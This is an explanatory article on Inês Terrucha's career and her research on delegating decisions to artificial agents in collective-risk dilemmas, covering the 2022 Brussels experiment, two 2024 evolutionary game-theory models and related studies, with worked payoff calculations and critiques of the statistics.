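# Inês Terrucha: career and research on cooperation through and with artificial agents

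## Terrucha's career and the game at the centre of her research

Inês Terrucha studies how people cooperate when they let a program decide for them or when their group includes programs. She is a postdoctoral researcher in social psychologist Nils Köbis's group at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. In 2024 she received a joint doctorate from Ghent University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB).

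Most of Terrucha's work so far is in four journal papers published between 2022 and 2025. All four use the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which group members pay into a common account and risk losing whatever they kept if the total falls short of a target. In the simplest version, people play the game themselves. Terrucha and her co-authors also study people who play through an artificial delegate, a program that a participant chooses or configures before the game and cannot change during play, and hybrid groups made up of people and artificial agents. Two of the papers report experiments, and the other two present mathematical models from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population whose members copy those who earn more.

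When this work began, it was unclear whether delegation would make people more or less cooperative. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier experiments and found conflicting results. One comparison of more than 90 studies found that people acted more selfishly when computer players were present, while Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated more when they programmed an agent to act for them. Both findings can be true, since playing against a machine differs from playing through one. But the evidence on delegation alone was also mixed, because in negotiation and trading experiments people tended to build agents that followed the logic of game theory more closely than people do when they bargain directly.

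### The doctorate in Ghent and Brussels

Terrucha was supervised by Pieter Simoens at Ghent, where she worked in the computing laboratory IDLab, and by Tom Lenaerts at the VUB's Artificial Intelligence Lab. Lenaerts also runs a team at the Université libre de Bruxelles, the city's French-speaking university. Terrucha mentions only Lenaerts on her staff page in Duisburg, but the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2024) listed both supervisors in its invitation to her defence, and Lenaerts credits Simoens as co-supervisor in *The team*, a directory of present and former group members.

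Research Foundation Flanders, the region's public funder of basic research, funded the work through grant G054919N. The grant paid for the Flemish side of a project called DELICIOS, short for "Delegation of Decision-Making to Autonomous Agents in Socio-Technical Systems". Terrucha, Simoens and Lenaerts acknowledge the grant in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Domingos and colleagues, 2025). *The art of compensation* (2022), the preprint describing one of the two models, also lists it in the acknowledgements.

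According to *An integrated approach to study the delegation of conflict-of-interest decisions*, the DELICIOS grant's entry in the Flemish research register (researchportal.be), the technology for delegating social and economic transactions to a program seemed to exist already, yet hardly anyone used more than a basic digital assistant. The applicants thought this might be because too little was known about when people trust such a delegate and how to design one. They planned to build computer models of agents and test them in experiments around the public goods game, in which players individually pay for something that benefits everyone. They also wanted to study the agent as it progressed from observer to adviser to fully autonomous delegate.

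That was the view in 2019, and it helps to explain why the programs in Terrucha's early work are so simple. The 2022 experiment uses no language models, and its most flexible delegate is a rule with five numbers.

The University of Luxembourg was the foreign partner, with its own grant from the Luxembourg National Research Fund. Jean Botev led that side, according to the university's *Research project DELICIOS*. In *DELICIOS*, project member Ningyuan Sun describes experiments on whether virtual and augmented reality, and an agent's look and manner, change people's willingness to delegate to it. Terrucha's papers belong to the other half of the project, which studies what an agent with no face does with its owner's money. Sun dates the project to 2019–2023. The grant in the Flemish register ended on 31 December 2022, so the Luxembourg part may have run longer.

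It is unclear exactly when Terrucha joined. The earliest dated records are from early 2021. Researchportal.be lists her as a member of the VUB's computer science department from 15 February 2021 to 14 February 2023, and the March 2021 preprint of the first experiment lists her at IDLab. In 2021 she also co-wrote a three-page conference paper outside the main line of her doctorate, *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for strategy extraction in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, with Cami, Simoens and Yara Khaluf, also of Ghent. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a player's observed moves.

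She defended her thesis, Terrucha (2024), in *Delegation of Conflict-of-Interest Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, on 26 August 2024 in the Jozef Plateau auditorium in Ghent, for the degree of Doctor of Sciences. Its title repeats most of the Flemish grant's. Hennie De Schepper of Ghent chaired the jury and Ann Nowé of the VUB was its secretary. The other members were Tony Belpaeme of Ghent, Fernando Santos of the University of Amsterdam and Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London. (Anyone who looks up the VUB's invitation will find a second title on it, about disease-causing gene variants. It has nothing to do with Terrucha and looks like a leftover from another candidate's invitation.)

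According to its abstract, the thesis begins with experiments in which people who delegated behaved more prosocially, but their groups did not necessarily avoid the collective loss more often. Terrucha suspected that errors in programming the delegates might be the reason, so she built a model in which the only difference is that people who delegate make mistakes before the game and people who play in person make them during it. The thesis then examines the long run, and teams of people and programs facing such dilemmas together. Terrucha concludes that delegation could benefit society, but argues for controlled deployment of the agents to make sure that it does.

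*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, summarises the model of mistakes. In it, Terrucha and Lenaerts write that understanding how delegation choices affect alignment is "fundamental". By alignment they mean whether people end up with the result they wanted, whatever they told the program to do.

Sources differ on how many papers Terrucha's doctorate produced. In August 2024 the VUB credited her with four co-authored papers in international journals, while Terrucha writes on her staff page that the dissertation produced three publications, one of them in PNAS, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Only three journal papers, the experiment of May 2022 and the models of February and May 2024, had appeared by the day of the defence. The PNAS paper came out in June 2025, so the VUB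 probably counted it before publication. Terrucha's three include the PNAS paper, so they cannot be the three that were already in print. She most likely counts only the papers on which she is first author, which are the two models and the PNAS paper. Elias Fernández Domingos is first author of the 2022 experiment.

### Collaborators

Fernández Domingos, the collaborator whose work is closest to Terrucha's, began this research before she did. He finished his doctorate in December 2020, under Lenaerts and Juan C. Burguillo of the University of Vigo, on coordinating human and agent behaviour in collective-risk scenarios. The 2022 paper compares its delegates with human-only groups from one of his earlier experiments. He remains in Brussels, where he is working at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel until September 2027 on a theory of delegation to artificial systems and hybrid interaction with them.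 The research programme that Terrucha joined as a doctoral student has therefore continued there since she left.

| Collaborator | Where they work | 2022 experiment | 2024 model of mistakes | 2024 model of hybrid groups | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Lenaerts | VUB and Université libre de Bruxelles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Elias Fernández Domingos | VUB and Université libre de Bruxelles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
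| Pieter Simoens | Ghent University | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Francisco C. Santos | University of Lisbon | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rémi Suchon | Anthropo-Lab, Université Catholique de Lille | yes | no | no | yes |

Suchon, who was at the Université libre de Bruxelles at the time of the first experiment, co-authored both experiments but neither model. Burguillo and Jelena Grujić, then at the VUB, co-authored only the 2022 paper with Terrucha. Six of that paper's authors, including Terrucha, deposited its data in the public repository Dryad in May 2022.

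Two people called Santos are easy to confuse. Francisco C. Santos, the co-author, is a full professor and vice-rector in Lisbon. Fernando P. Santos, who sat on the jury, works in Amsterdam and did not co-write any of the four papers. Both have visited Lenaerts's team.

### Work since the doctorate

The Duisburg group is called Human Understanding of Algorithms and Machines (HUAM). It belongs to the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security, one of four centres that three universities in the Ruhr region set up in 2021. Terrucha changed discipline as well as country when she joined it. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen, Köbis took a doctorate in social psychology in Amsterdam and works on corruption, unethical behaviour and social norms, and more recently on AI. The group combines experiments with large surveys and data from people's daily lives.

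Köbis has also studied the harms of delegation. In September 2025 he and seven colleagues published *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* in *Nature*. Terrucha is not a co-author, and her staff page gives a more optimistic summary of what she has learned so far, which is that AI "can strengthen human cooperation and agency". The two positions are compatible, since paying into a common account and telling the truth are different tasks. For the same reason, a result about one game may not apply to delegation in general.

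Terrucha describes her current work as two tracks. The first continues her doctoral research, using experiments with money at stake to study delegation across several social dilemmas. She asks when handing a choice to different systems helps or harms other people, and what kinds of design and accountability make the outcome fairer. The second track, which is new for her, uses experience sampling, a method in which participants answer short surveys repeatedly during their daily lives. She wants to find out what people use AI for, when and why they turn to it, and how it affects their mood, their motivation and what they do next. The two tracks complement each other because a game with fixed payoffs allows clean comparisons between people who delegate and people who do not, but cannot show whether anyone would delegate such a decision in daily life.

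Terrucha's fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study of the University of Amsterdam belongs to this second track. She and Shaul Shalvi of that university proposed to study whether asking a chatbot for advice resembles what sociologists call a weak tie, a brief, frequent contact with little intimacy, such as a chat with an acquaintance. Earlier research links such contacts with happiness and a sense of belonging. If conversations with AI replace these contacts rather than add to them, a pleasant exchange with a chatbot might still leave a person worse off over a month. On the institute's website, Terrucha describes the project as work still to be done and gives no findings or dates for the stay.

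HUAM's selected publications, which run to August 2026, include no results from either track. The only one Terrucha co-wrote is the PNAS paper from her doctorate. The selection may omit some of her work, and studies of this kind take a long time to appear. For now, any account of her findings has to rely on the four papers she wrote with the Belgian group.

Neither Terrucha nor her universities give the dates when she enrolled for the doctorate and started in Duisburg, or list her earlier degrees. She may have worked in theoretical physics first. Terrucha, Vernieri and Lemos (2019), in *Covariant action for bouncing cosmologies in modified Gauss-Bonnet gravity*, asked whether a modified theory of gravity allows a universe that contracts and then rebounds instead of starting from a singularity. The first author was an Inês Terrucha at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the engineering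 school where Francisco C. Santos also had a post in 2021. Moving from theoretical physics to game theory is not unusual, but no available source identifies the two as the same person, and the shared name and city are not enough to establish it.

### The collective-risk dilemma

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. The standard example is climate policy, where every country would like the others to pay for emissions cuts, but all may suffer if the total cuts are too small. Domingos and colleagues also give antibiotic overuse and collective hunting as examples. Players in this game pay to avoid an uncertain loss, whereas players in an ordinary public goods game pay to gain something.

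The version in the 2022 experiment has six players and ten rounds. Each player starts with 40 units of experimental money and pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account every round. Everyone can see what the others paid in the previous round. If the group has paid in at least 120 units by the end of the tenth round, all players keep what they have left. If not, they lose it all with a probability of 90%. This probability is the game's risk, which Milinski's team varied. According to Domingos and colleagues, players began to contribute substantially only when the risk was as high as 90%.

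The level of risk matters so much because it determines what share of their remaining money players can expect to lose if their group misses the target. A player who starts with E and pays a total of c takes home E − c if the group succeeds. If the group fails and the risk is p, the player keeps that amount only with probability 1 − p, so the expected payoff is (1 − p)(E − c).

With six players and a target of 120, a fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes that much, everyone keeps 20. If nobody contributes anything, each player expects to keep 0.1 × 40 = 4 units at 90% risk. At 50% risk, each expects 0.5 × 40 = 20 units, the same as if everyone had contributed their fair share. A player who cares only about average earnings would therefore be indifferent between the two outcomes at 50% risk, and below 50% would be better off if nobody contributed.

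The dilemma remains even when the risk is high. If five players pay 24 units each, they reach the target without the sixth, who keeps all 40 units while they each keep 16. A player who expects the others to pay nothing has no reason to pay either, since 40 units alone can't reach the target of 120. At 90% risk, "everyone pays 20" and "nobody pays" are therefore both stable, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone. Which of the two a group ends up in depends on what its members expect of each other.

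A group does worst when it narrowly misses the target. Six artificial delegates that each pay 2 units per round collect exactly the required 120 over ten rounds. If one of them pays nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, the group finishes on 118. Each of the five players whose delegates paid the full 20 then expects 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, half of what they would have expected if nobody had paid. People playing for themselves could notice the gap before the last round and one of them could pay 4, but a delegate will do that only if its owner thought of it beforehand.

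## The 2022 Brussels experiment: letting a program play

The first of the two experiments took place in a laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups reach the target more often when a program plays for each member. The participants, mostly students aged 19 to 33, played the six-player game at 90% risk.

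### Four versions of the game

The control groups, in which people played for themselves, came from an earlier paper, *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020), in which Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues studied what happens when players are unsure how many rounds they have. The 12 control groups knew they would play ten rounds.

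In the "delegate" treatment, 90 people each picked one of five ready-made delegates. Three of these pay a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A compensator pays only if the other five members together paid 10 units or less in the previous round, and a reciprocal delegate pays only if they paid 10 or more. Ten units is the fair share of 2 from each of the five. All the delegates stop paying once the account holds 120. Participants knew the delegates only by letters, so a flattering name could not influence their choice. After choosing, they could only watch.

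In the "customize" treatment, 48 people each configured a delegate by setting five numbers: the opening payment, a threshold between 0 and 20, and three payments to make depending on whether the other five members' total in the previous round was above, equal to or below that threshold. This allowed more than 800 different delegates. The treatment served as a check on the first, where any rise in the success rate might have been due to the short menu of ready-made delegates.

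Suppose someone sets the opening payment to 2 and the threshold to 10, and tells the delegate to pay 0 if the others' total in the previous round was above the threshold, 2 if it was at the threshold and 4 if it was below. In round 1 the delegate pays 2. If the others pay 12 in total, the delegate pays nothing in round 2. If the others then pay only 8, it pays 4 in round 3. If they pay 10 in that round, the group will have collected 14, 8 and 14 units, or 36 in total, which is exactly on pace. The delegate compensates by paying more after the others have paid little and less after they have paid a lot.

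The delegate always reacts one round late, though, which can cause problems. Suppose all six members configure a delegate to open with 2 and afterwards to pay 4 if the others' sum in the previous round was below 10, and otherwise nothing. All six delegates pay 2 in round 1. The others' sum is then exactly 10 for each delegate, so none of them pays in round 2. They all pay 4 in round 3 and nothing in round 4, and they keep alternating until the game ends with 108 units in the account. If they had opened with 4, they would have collected exactly 120.

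In the "nudge" treatment, 48 people played in hybrid groups of three people and three artificial agents. The experimenters deliberately set up a best case by taking the agents from groups that had reached the target in the customize treatment. Participants knew that other people had designed the agents, but not which members of their group were agents. The experimenters hoped that reliable agents would encourage the people to pay more.

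### Success rates

| Treatment | People | Groups | Groups that reached the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only (control) | 72 | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made delegates | 90 | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |
| Configured delegates | 48 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Hybrid groups | 48 | 16 | 11 | 68.8% |

(The article gives a total of 246 participants, of whom 174 took part in the three treatments with programs. Its own treatment counts add up to 258 and 186, and only those fit the number of groups.)

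Groups that delegated succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than control groups. That would be a large effect if real, but with so few groups it could easily be luck. If delegation had no effect, the probability of a difference at least as large as that between 13 of 15 groups and 8 of 12 would be about 0.36 by Fisher's exact test. Pooling the two kinds of delegate, for 20 successes in 23 groups, lowers it to about 0.20. These probabilities were calculated from the published counts because the article's main text gives the percentages without a test. An experiment would need roughly 70 groups, or more than 400 people, in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 67% and 87%. The numbers are small partly because COVID-19 prevented further sessions of the customize and nudge treatments.

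Another difficulty is that the control came from a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play in person or delegate. Results for human groups also vary considerably between studies. At the same 90% risk, only 5 of the 10 groups in Milinski's original experiment reached the target, although Milinski's team presented the game as being about climate change and the Brussels team did not. The success rates of the two all-human samples therefore differ by 17 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between playing and delegating.

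The counts are compatible with a substantial benefit from delegation and also with no benefit. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a recent review that Lenaerts co-wrote, says that delegates raised group success "significantly", which the counts don't justify.

### The delegates people chose

The choices of delegate are better evidence than the success rates, because 138 people each made one independently before the game began. In the preprint, Domingos and colleagues report that the most popular ready-made delegates were the compensator and the one that always pays 2. Compared with the predictions of an evolutionary model based on the human control, more people picked the reciprocal delegate and the one that always pays 4, and fewer picked the one that never pays. Most participants said in the survey that they had wanted the group to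 succeed rather than to earn as much as possible for themselves.

The configured delegates were similar. About 31% always paid 2, 41% compensated in some way, 10% were reciprocal, and only 8% never paid. So people who had to delegate mostly did not use the program to free-ride. It is less clear whether they cooperated more than they would have in person, because the benchmark for the ready-made delegates is a model's prediction rather than a direct count of how people in the control behaved.

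The authors are ambivalent about compensation. They call it mostly selfish, because compensators are happy to let others contribute, and they want future work to encourage reciprocity instead. Yet compensation was the most common pattern among configured delegates, and seven of those eight groups reached the target. The preference for reciprocity may come partly from the 2020 study, in which Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that successful groups reciprocated if they did not know when the game would end. They did not find this pattern when the deadline was fixed, and successful players then leaned slightly towards compensation.

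Payoffs varied more in all three treatments than in the control. A group can succeed even when its members contribute very unequally. If three delegates contribute 4 units every round and three never contribute, the group collects 120 units in ten rounds. The owners of the first three keep nothing and the other owners keep 40 units each, but the group counts as a success just like one in which everybody keeps 20. Fewer failed groups should by themselves have narrowed the spread of payoffs, since failure usually leaves everyone with nothing. The wider spread among people who delegated therefore probably comes from unequal contributions.

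Most participants did not want to delegate again. Nesta, the British innovation foundation that funded the experiment, published the figures in its June 2020 report *Combining Crowds and Machines*. Of the 89 people who answered after using a ready-made delegate, 24.7% would delegate again, compared with 35.4% of the 48 who had configured one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that configuring a delegate increases trust in it. That is plausible, but the difference is weak evidence with samples this small (p is roughly 0.2 on the same test).

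The 2022 article attributes the general reluctance to a wish to keep control in each round, while Han and colleagues suggest that the unequal payoffs put people off. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also asked people in these two treatments to compare letting a program play, which they had just done, with playing the game themselves, which none of them had tried.

### People and agents in the same group

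Hybrid groups reached the target about as often as human-only groups, and the authors accept that their hypothesis about nudging was wrong. After the second round, paying 4 units and paying nothing were both more common among people in successful hybrid groups than among people in successful human-only groups, so contributions were more polarised. Larger early payments help by leaving less to coordinate in the last rounds, but here they did not lead to more successes overall.

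After the game, the experimenters asked whether the humans or the agents had contributed more. In the five hybrid groups that failed, 80% of the 15 people believed the humans had, but the agents had contributed almost the same amount (about 0.3% more). In the successful groups, 48% of the 33 people believed the humans had, although the agents had contributed about 8% more.

The paper concludes that people blame agents for failure. That may be right, but the evidence is 12 people from five groups. Among all 48 participants, 28 thought the humans had paid more, which is close to what guessing would produce. The answers in failed groups also have a simpler explanation. Every respondent was human, and people who have just lost their money may prefer to think their own side did its part.

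A much larger study did find a bias against supposed AI players. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. The gap was similar when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person. Members of the Brussels hybrid groups could not discriminate in this way because they did not know which players were human. If others can recognise a delegate, its owner may earn less, although bargaining over a prize is a different task from jointly avoiding a loss.

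### From preprint to headline

The title changed from "promotes cooperation" in the preprint of March 2021 to "fosters prosocial behaviors" in the article of May 2022. Domingos and colleagues don't explain the change, but the new wording fits the evidence a little better, since the choice of delegates is better supported than the rise in success. They still claim in the abstract that group success increases. In the preprint, they acknowledge limits in the size and age range of the sample and note that they tested only a high risk.

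Nesta had already drawn a much broader lesson in 2020. It had funded 12 experiments with up to £20,000 each, and the first of its seven conclusions was "To make better decisions, delegate to AI". The AI was a simple rule, and a better decision meant reaching the target in one laboratory game. Later in the report, Nesta is more careful, noting that most participants would rather play themselves and offering the psychological explanation only as a possibility. It also gives the human-only success rate as 64%, which no whole number of successes in 12 groups can produce.

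### Delegates as commitment devices

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation works because a delegate is a commitment device, which binds a person to a course of action in advance. Someone playing in person may intend to pay a fair share, then see another member pay nothing and stop paying too, out of anger or fear of being exploited. Someone who delegates decides before seeing what anyone else does and can't change that decision. Having to choose at the start also makes people think about how the game will end.

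As evidence, the authors point out that most people in the human-only and hybrid groups opened with 2 units, but payments of 2 became less common as the game went on. They read this as people signalling that they will cooperate and then failing to follow through. They also offer another explanation, that people wait to see what others pay and make up the difference near the end. The control data fit this second explanation quite well. Only 10 of the 48 people in the successful control groups paid 2 units in every round, so departing from the fair payment was normal even in groups that reached the target.

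The experiment can't isolate the effect of commitment. Unlike the control group, people who delegated had to decide in advance, had a list of strategies or a form in front of them, and had a machine carry out their decision. A treatment in which people could replace their delegate halfway through would have shown how much being bound matters, and one with a binding plan but no program would have shown whether the machine matters. The article cites some evidence on the second question from other games, in which de Melo and colleagues found that people behaved as fairly when they stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation as when they programmed an agent. This supports the idea that deciding in advance makes people fairer, but suggests that they don't need an artificial delegate for it.

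A further problem is that many delegates are conditional. A reciprocal delegate stops paying when the others pay too little, as a disappointed human player might, and the effect on the group's account is the same whether or not its owner feels angry. Selfish people are also committed to their choices as firmly as generous ones. The explanation therefore works only if most people choose cooperative delegates, as they seem to have done in Brussels.

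Terrucha and colleagues kept the idea of the commitment device in their 2025 paper, although delegation did not raise the success rate in that experiment. Being bound to a plan helps only if the plan is sound. The six delegates that stop at 108 units would fail however much their owners wanted to reach the target.

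## Two models from 2024: mistaken delegates and mixed groups

Terrucha used two models from evolutionary game theory to study how people's own contributions change after they have worked alongside artificial agents for a long time, and how much harm a badly configured delegate does. The Brussels experiment could not answer either question.

The modeller first calculates what each strategy earns in every possible group. A population of simulated individuals, 100 in both papers, then plays the game repeatedly. Now and then one individual compares earnings with another and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other strategy earns on average and β sets how much earnings matter. The probability is one half if the two earn the same, and it rises towards 1 as the gap widens. With β = 2, the value in the first model, a gap of 0.1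 gives a probability of 0.55 and a gap of 0.8 gives 0.83. Occasionally an individual switches strategy at random, called a mutation in biology, so no strategy disappears for good. The results are long-run averages, weighted by how much time the population spends in each state. The simulated individuals do not reason about the game. The model shows which way the incentives push a population, but it tells us much less about what six particular people would do in a laboratory.

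### Three contributors out of six

In *The art of compensation*, a group of six plays a single round. Each member starts with 1 unit and contributes either 0.1 or nothing. If at least three contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, they all lose it with probability r, the risk. When j members contribute, the expected payoffs are:

- for someone who does not contribute, π(j) = 1 if j is at least 3, and 1 − r otherwise;
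- for someone who contributes, 0.1 less in either case.

(The second line is a little too harsh. A contributor who loses everything should end with 0, but the formula gives −0.1.)

Some members are artificial agents whose behaviour never changes. The others, the "adaptive individuals", stand in for people and can copy one another. If i adaptive individuals contribute and the group has a agents, the expected payoff is

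Π(i, a, p) = p · π(i + a) + (1 − p) · π(i),

again with 0.1 subtracted for a contributor. With probability p, all the agents contribute, and with probability 1 − p, none of them does. They never split.

Take three agents and three adaptive individuals. If the agents contribute, the group is safe and anyone else's contribution is wasted. If they abstain, all three individuals have to contribute. A contribution therefore changes the outcome only when the agents abstain and both of the other individuals contribute. Calling the chance of the latter q, contributing pays if

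(1 − p) × r × q > 0.1.

If both others are certain to contribute, q is 1 and whether contributing is worthwhile depends on the agents' reliability. At 90% risk, it is worthwhile as long as p is below about 0.89. At 20% risk, p has to be below 0.5.

Usually the others are not certain to contribute. If a share x of the population contributes, q is roughly x². At 90% risk, with agents that never contribute, contributing earns more than not contributing once a third of the population does it. This threshold rises to 47% with agents that contribute half the time, and to 75% with agents that contribute 80% of the time. Below the threshold, the population drifts towards contributing nothing, even though everyone would earn more if they all contributed.

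Averaging the advantage of contributing over all values of x gives a rough estimate of the state in which the population spends most of its time. This average is (1 − p)r/3 − 0.1, which is positive only if (1 − p)r is above 0.3. Cooperation therefore prevails at 90% risk while p is below about 0.67, and it never prevails when the risk is below 30%.

This explains why, at high risk, groups do well when the agents seldom contribute and when they nearly always do, but less well in between. When the agents contribute half the time, the individuals make up for them and the group succeeds in well over 90% of games. When the agents contribute 75% of the time, the individuals no longer do this, so the group succeeds only when the agents contribute, and it fails more often than it did with the less reliable agents.

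The incentives alone explain the harmful range, which at 90% risk runs from a p of roughly 0.67 to 0.89. Within it, individuals would earn more if they all contributed, but they seldom reach that outcome. Above 0.89, they are better off leaving the work to the agents. The authors suggest that a mismatch between expectations and the agents' actual effort may have led the individuals to relax too much, but individuals in this model have no expectations. The agents' contributions cost nobody anything in these payoffs, an assumption the authors called possibly unrealistic in the 2022 preprint.

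### When the agents act as one block

With four agents and two adaptive individuals, the individuals never contribute, except by mutation. If the agents contribute, the target of three contributions is already met, and if they abstain, two people cannot meet it. Either way, contributing costs an individual 0.1 and does not affect whether the group succeeds, so the success rate is p, whatever the risk.

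That result depends on the agents acting together. If each of the four instead decides independently and contributes half the time, exactly two contribute with probability 0.375 and exactly one with probability 0.25. At 90% risk, an individual's contribution is worth 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.34 if the other individual abstains and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23 if the other contributes. Both values exceed the cost of 0.1, so both individuals should contribute. The prediction changes from no cooperation to full cooperation even though the agents' average behaviour stays the same.

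Several copies of the same program could plausibly act as a block. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play the ten-round game from the Brussels experiment. When six copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played together, almost all of them paid nothing in the last round. Agents with different makers or owners have less reason to act alike.

Compensation also depends on the target. The 2024 article keeps the target at three contributors out of six, which the three adaptive individuals can meet on their own, so they can compensate for agents that do not contribute. In the preprint, Terrucha and her co-authors also tried a target of five, and cooperative agents then raised cooperation among the individuals. A group with that target needs at least two of its three agents to contribute, so the individuals have a reason to contribute only if the agents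 probably will.

The preprint also simplifies two cases. Agents that always contribute have the same effect as reducing both the group size and the target by the number of agents, while agents that never contribute reduce only the group size. No such simplification works for agents that contribute some of the time.

### Replacing people or adding agents

The effect of replacing people with agents can be judged by comparing the mixed group with a group of six people, and the effect of adding agents to an existing team by comparing it with the team without them. The authors consider the second comparison more useful because they think AI should support people at work rather than replace them. The 2022 experiment made the first comparison, and success hardly changed.

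At low risk, agents help on either comparison. Suppose the risk is 20% and a group has four adaptive individuals and two agents that always contribute. The group needs only one more contributor, so an individual's contribution matters if none of the other three individuals contributes. Contributing gives an individual a higher expected payoff until about 21% of the population contributes, at which point roughly 60% of groups succeed. Without agents, a team of four or six that needs three contributors almost always fails, because the chance that one individual's contribution is decisive is never high enough to justify its cost.

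At high risk, people already do well on their own. Three people who must all contribute succeed in more than 90% of games at 90% risk, and so do six people who need three contributors. Adding three agents that contribute 75% of the time to the team of three lowers its success rate to about 75%. A group of four agents and two people does worse than six people unless the agents are very reliable. But two people alone can never reach a target of three contributors, so adding agents to them can only help, a result the authors concede looks obvious in hindsight.

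Agents can also reduce people's contributions without reducing the groups' success. In groups of six people at 90% risk, about 72% of the population contributes. When two of the six members are agents that always contribute, the share among the other four falls to about 52%, yet around 95% of groups still succeed. The authors worry that people might lose the capacity to cooperate, but their model doesn't include such a capacity. If the agents disappeared, the population in the model would return to its old behaviour through imitation.

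The authors see support for compensation in the 2022 experiment, but it is weak. People in the successful hybrid groups paid only slightly less than the agents did, whereas in the model people's contributions collapse. Testing the effect of adding agents would require human-only groups of several sizes, which the authors leave to future work.

Huynh and colleagues looked for compensation among language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 units over the ten rounds, but only 10.5 beside five copies of xAI's Grok 4.20, which habitually over-contributes. It held back even while the group was still short of the target, as a compensating player would. The experimenters did not randomise the opening contributions, so they do not treat this as proof of cause and effect. In Terrucha's model, risk drives compensation by adaptive individuals, but four of the five language models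 contributed nearly the same amount at every positive level of risk.

### Mistakes before the game and during it

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate* reuses the ten-round game from the Brussels experiment, again at 90% risk. Each individual intends to follow one of the five strategies used by the ready-made delegates in that experiment. The fixed strategies are unchanged, while the reciprocal and compensatory strategies both start by paying 2. After that, if the others paid an average of 0, 2 or 4 in the previous round, a reciprocal player pays 0, 2 or 4 respectively, and a compensatory player pays 4, 2 or 0.

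If nobody makes mistakes, it makes no difference whether people play by hand or through a delegate. The authors then introduce an error rate, the probability of a mistake at each opportunity. Someone playing by hand can make a mistake in any round. Delegates always play as programmed, but someone programming one can get any of its four settings wrong (the opening payment and the responses to averages of 0, 2 and 4), and someone choosing a ready-made delegate can pick the wrong one.

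| | Playing by hand | Programming a delegate | Choosing a delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for a mistake | 10 rounds | 4 settings | 1 choice |
| Chance of no mistake at a 10% error rate | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Higher success rate than by hand, up to an error rate of about | – | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Higher contributions than by hand, up to about | – | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Delegation prevails where it is optional, up to about | – | 0.09 | 0.38 |

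The values in the second row are 0.9¹⁰, 0.9⁴ and 0.9, and they explain much of the rest of the table. Delegation gives people fewer chances to make a mistake. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A wrong response to an average of 2 may spoil nine rounds, while a wrong response to an average of 0 may never be used. Choosing the wrong delegate is often harmless, because the reciprocal, compensatory and always-2 delegates all pay 2 per round when everyone else does. If a reciprocal player's mistake is equally likely to land on any of the other four delegates, only one mistake in four selects a delegate that never pays.

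Mistakes do so much damage because the cooperative strategies leave no margin for them. One missed payment can make a group whose members always pay 2 fail, leaving them worse off than if nobody had paid. Selfish players then do relatively well, and others copy them. With no mistakes, the reciprocal, compensatory and always-2 strategies each prevail about a third of the time. When people play the game themselves, the strategy of never paying starts to spread as soon as mistakes appear, though it never becomes the most common. Among people who delegate, it spreads more slowly but becomes the most common at an error rate of about 0.18 for programmed delegates and 0.3 for chosen ones.

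Higher contributions don't always bring more success, because a group that falls just short of the target gains nothing. At higher error rates, groups of cooperative players who play without delegates still contribute about 120 units on average, since some errors raise contributions and others lower them, but many of these groups miss the target. At error rates between 0.10 and 0.16, populations that program delegates succeed more often than populations that play without them, even though they contribute less.

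The results for contributions are also less robust than those for success. The advantage in contributions becomes too small to see in groups of four or in games of 25 rounds. The success advantage persists when the authors change the group size, the number of rounds or the strength of imitation, although the crossing points move.

### Who would choose to delegate

In a further version, individuals can choose whether to delegate, and the authors calculate the total share of time that delegating strategies prevail. Without mistakes, this share is one half, because delegating and playing by hand are then identical. It rises above one half at low error rates, then falls below one half at an error rate of about 0.09 for programmed delegates and 0.38 for chosen ones. At error rates between 0.09 and 0.16, a population would succeed more often if everyone had to program a delegate than if everyone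 played by hand, but individuals given the choice would mostly play by hand.

Ready-made delegates therefore do better in the model. The authors point out that this contradicts the 2022 survey, in which participants were more willing to delegate again if they had configured their own. The survey evidence was weak, but the model also omits what people were asked about, because its individuals care only about earnings, not control. Real people can usually see only what someone did, but the model's individuals copy what a more successful player meant to do, even if that player did something else by mistake.

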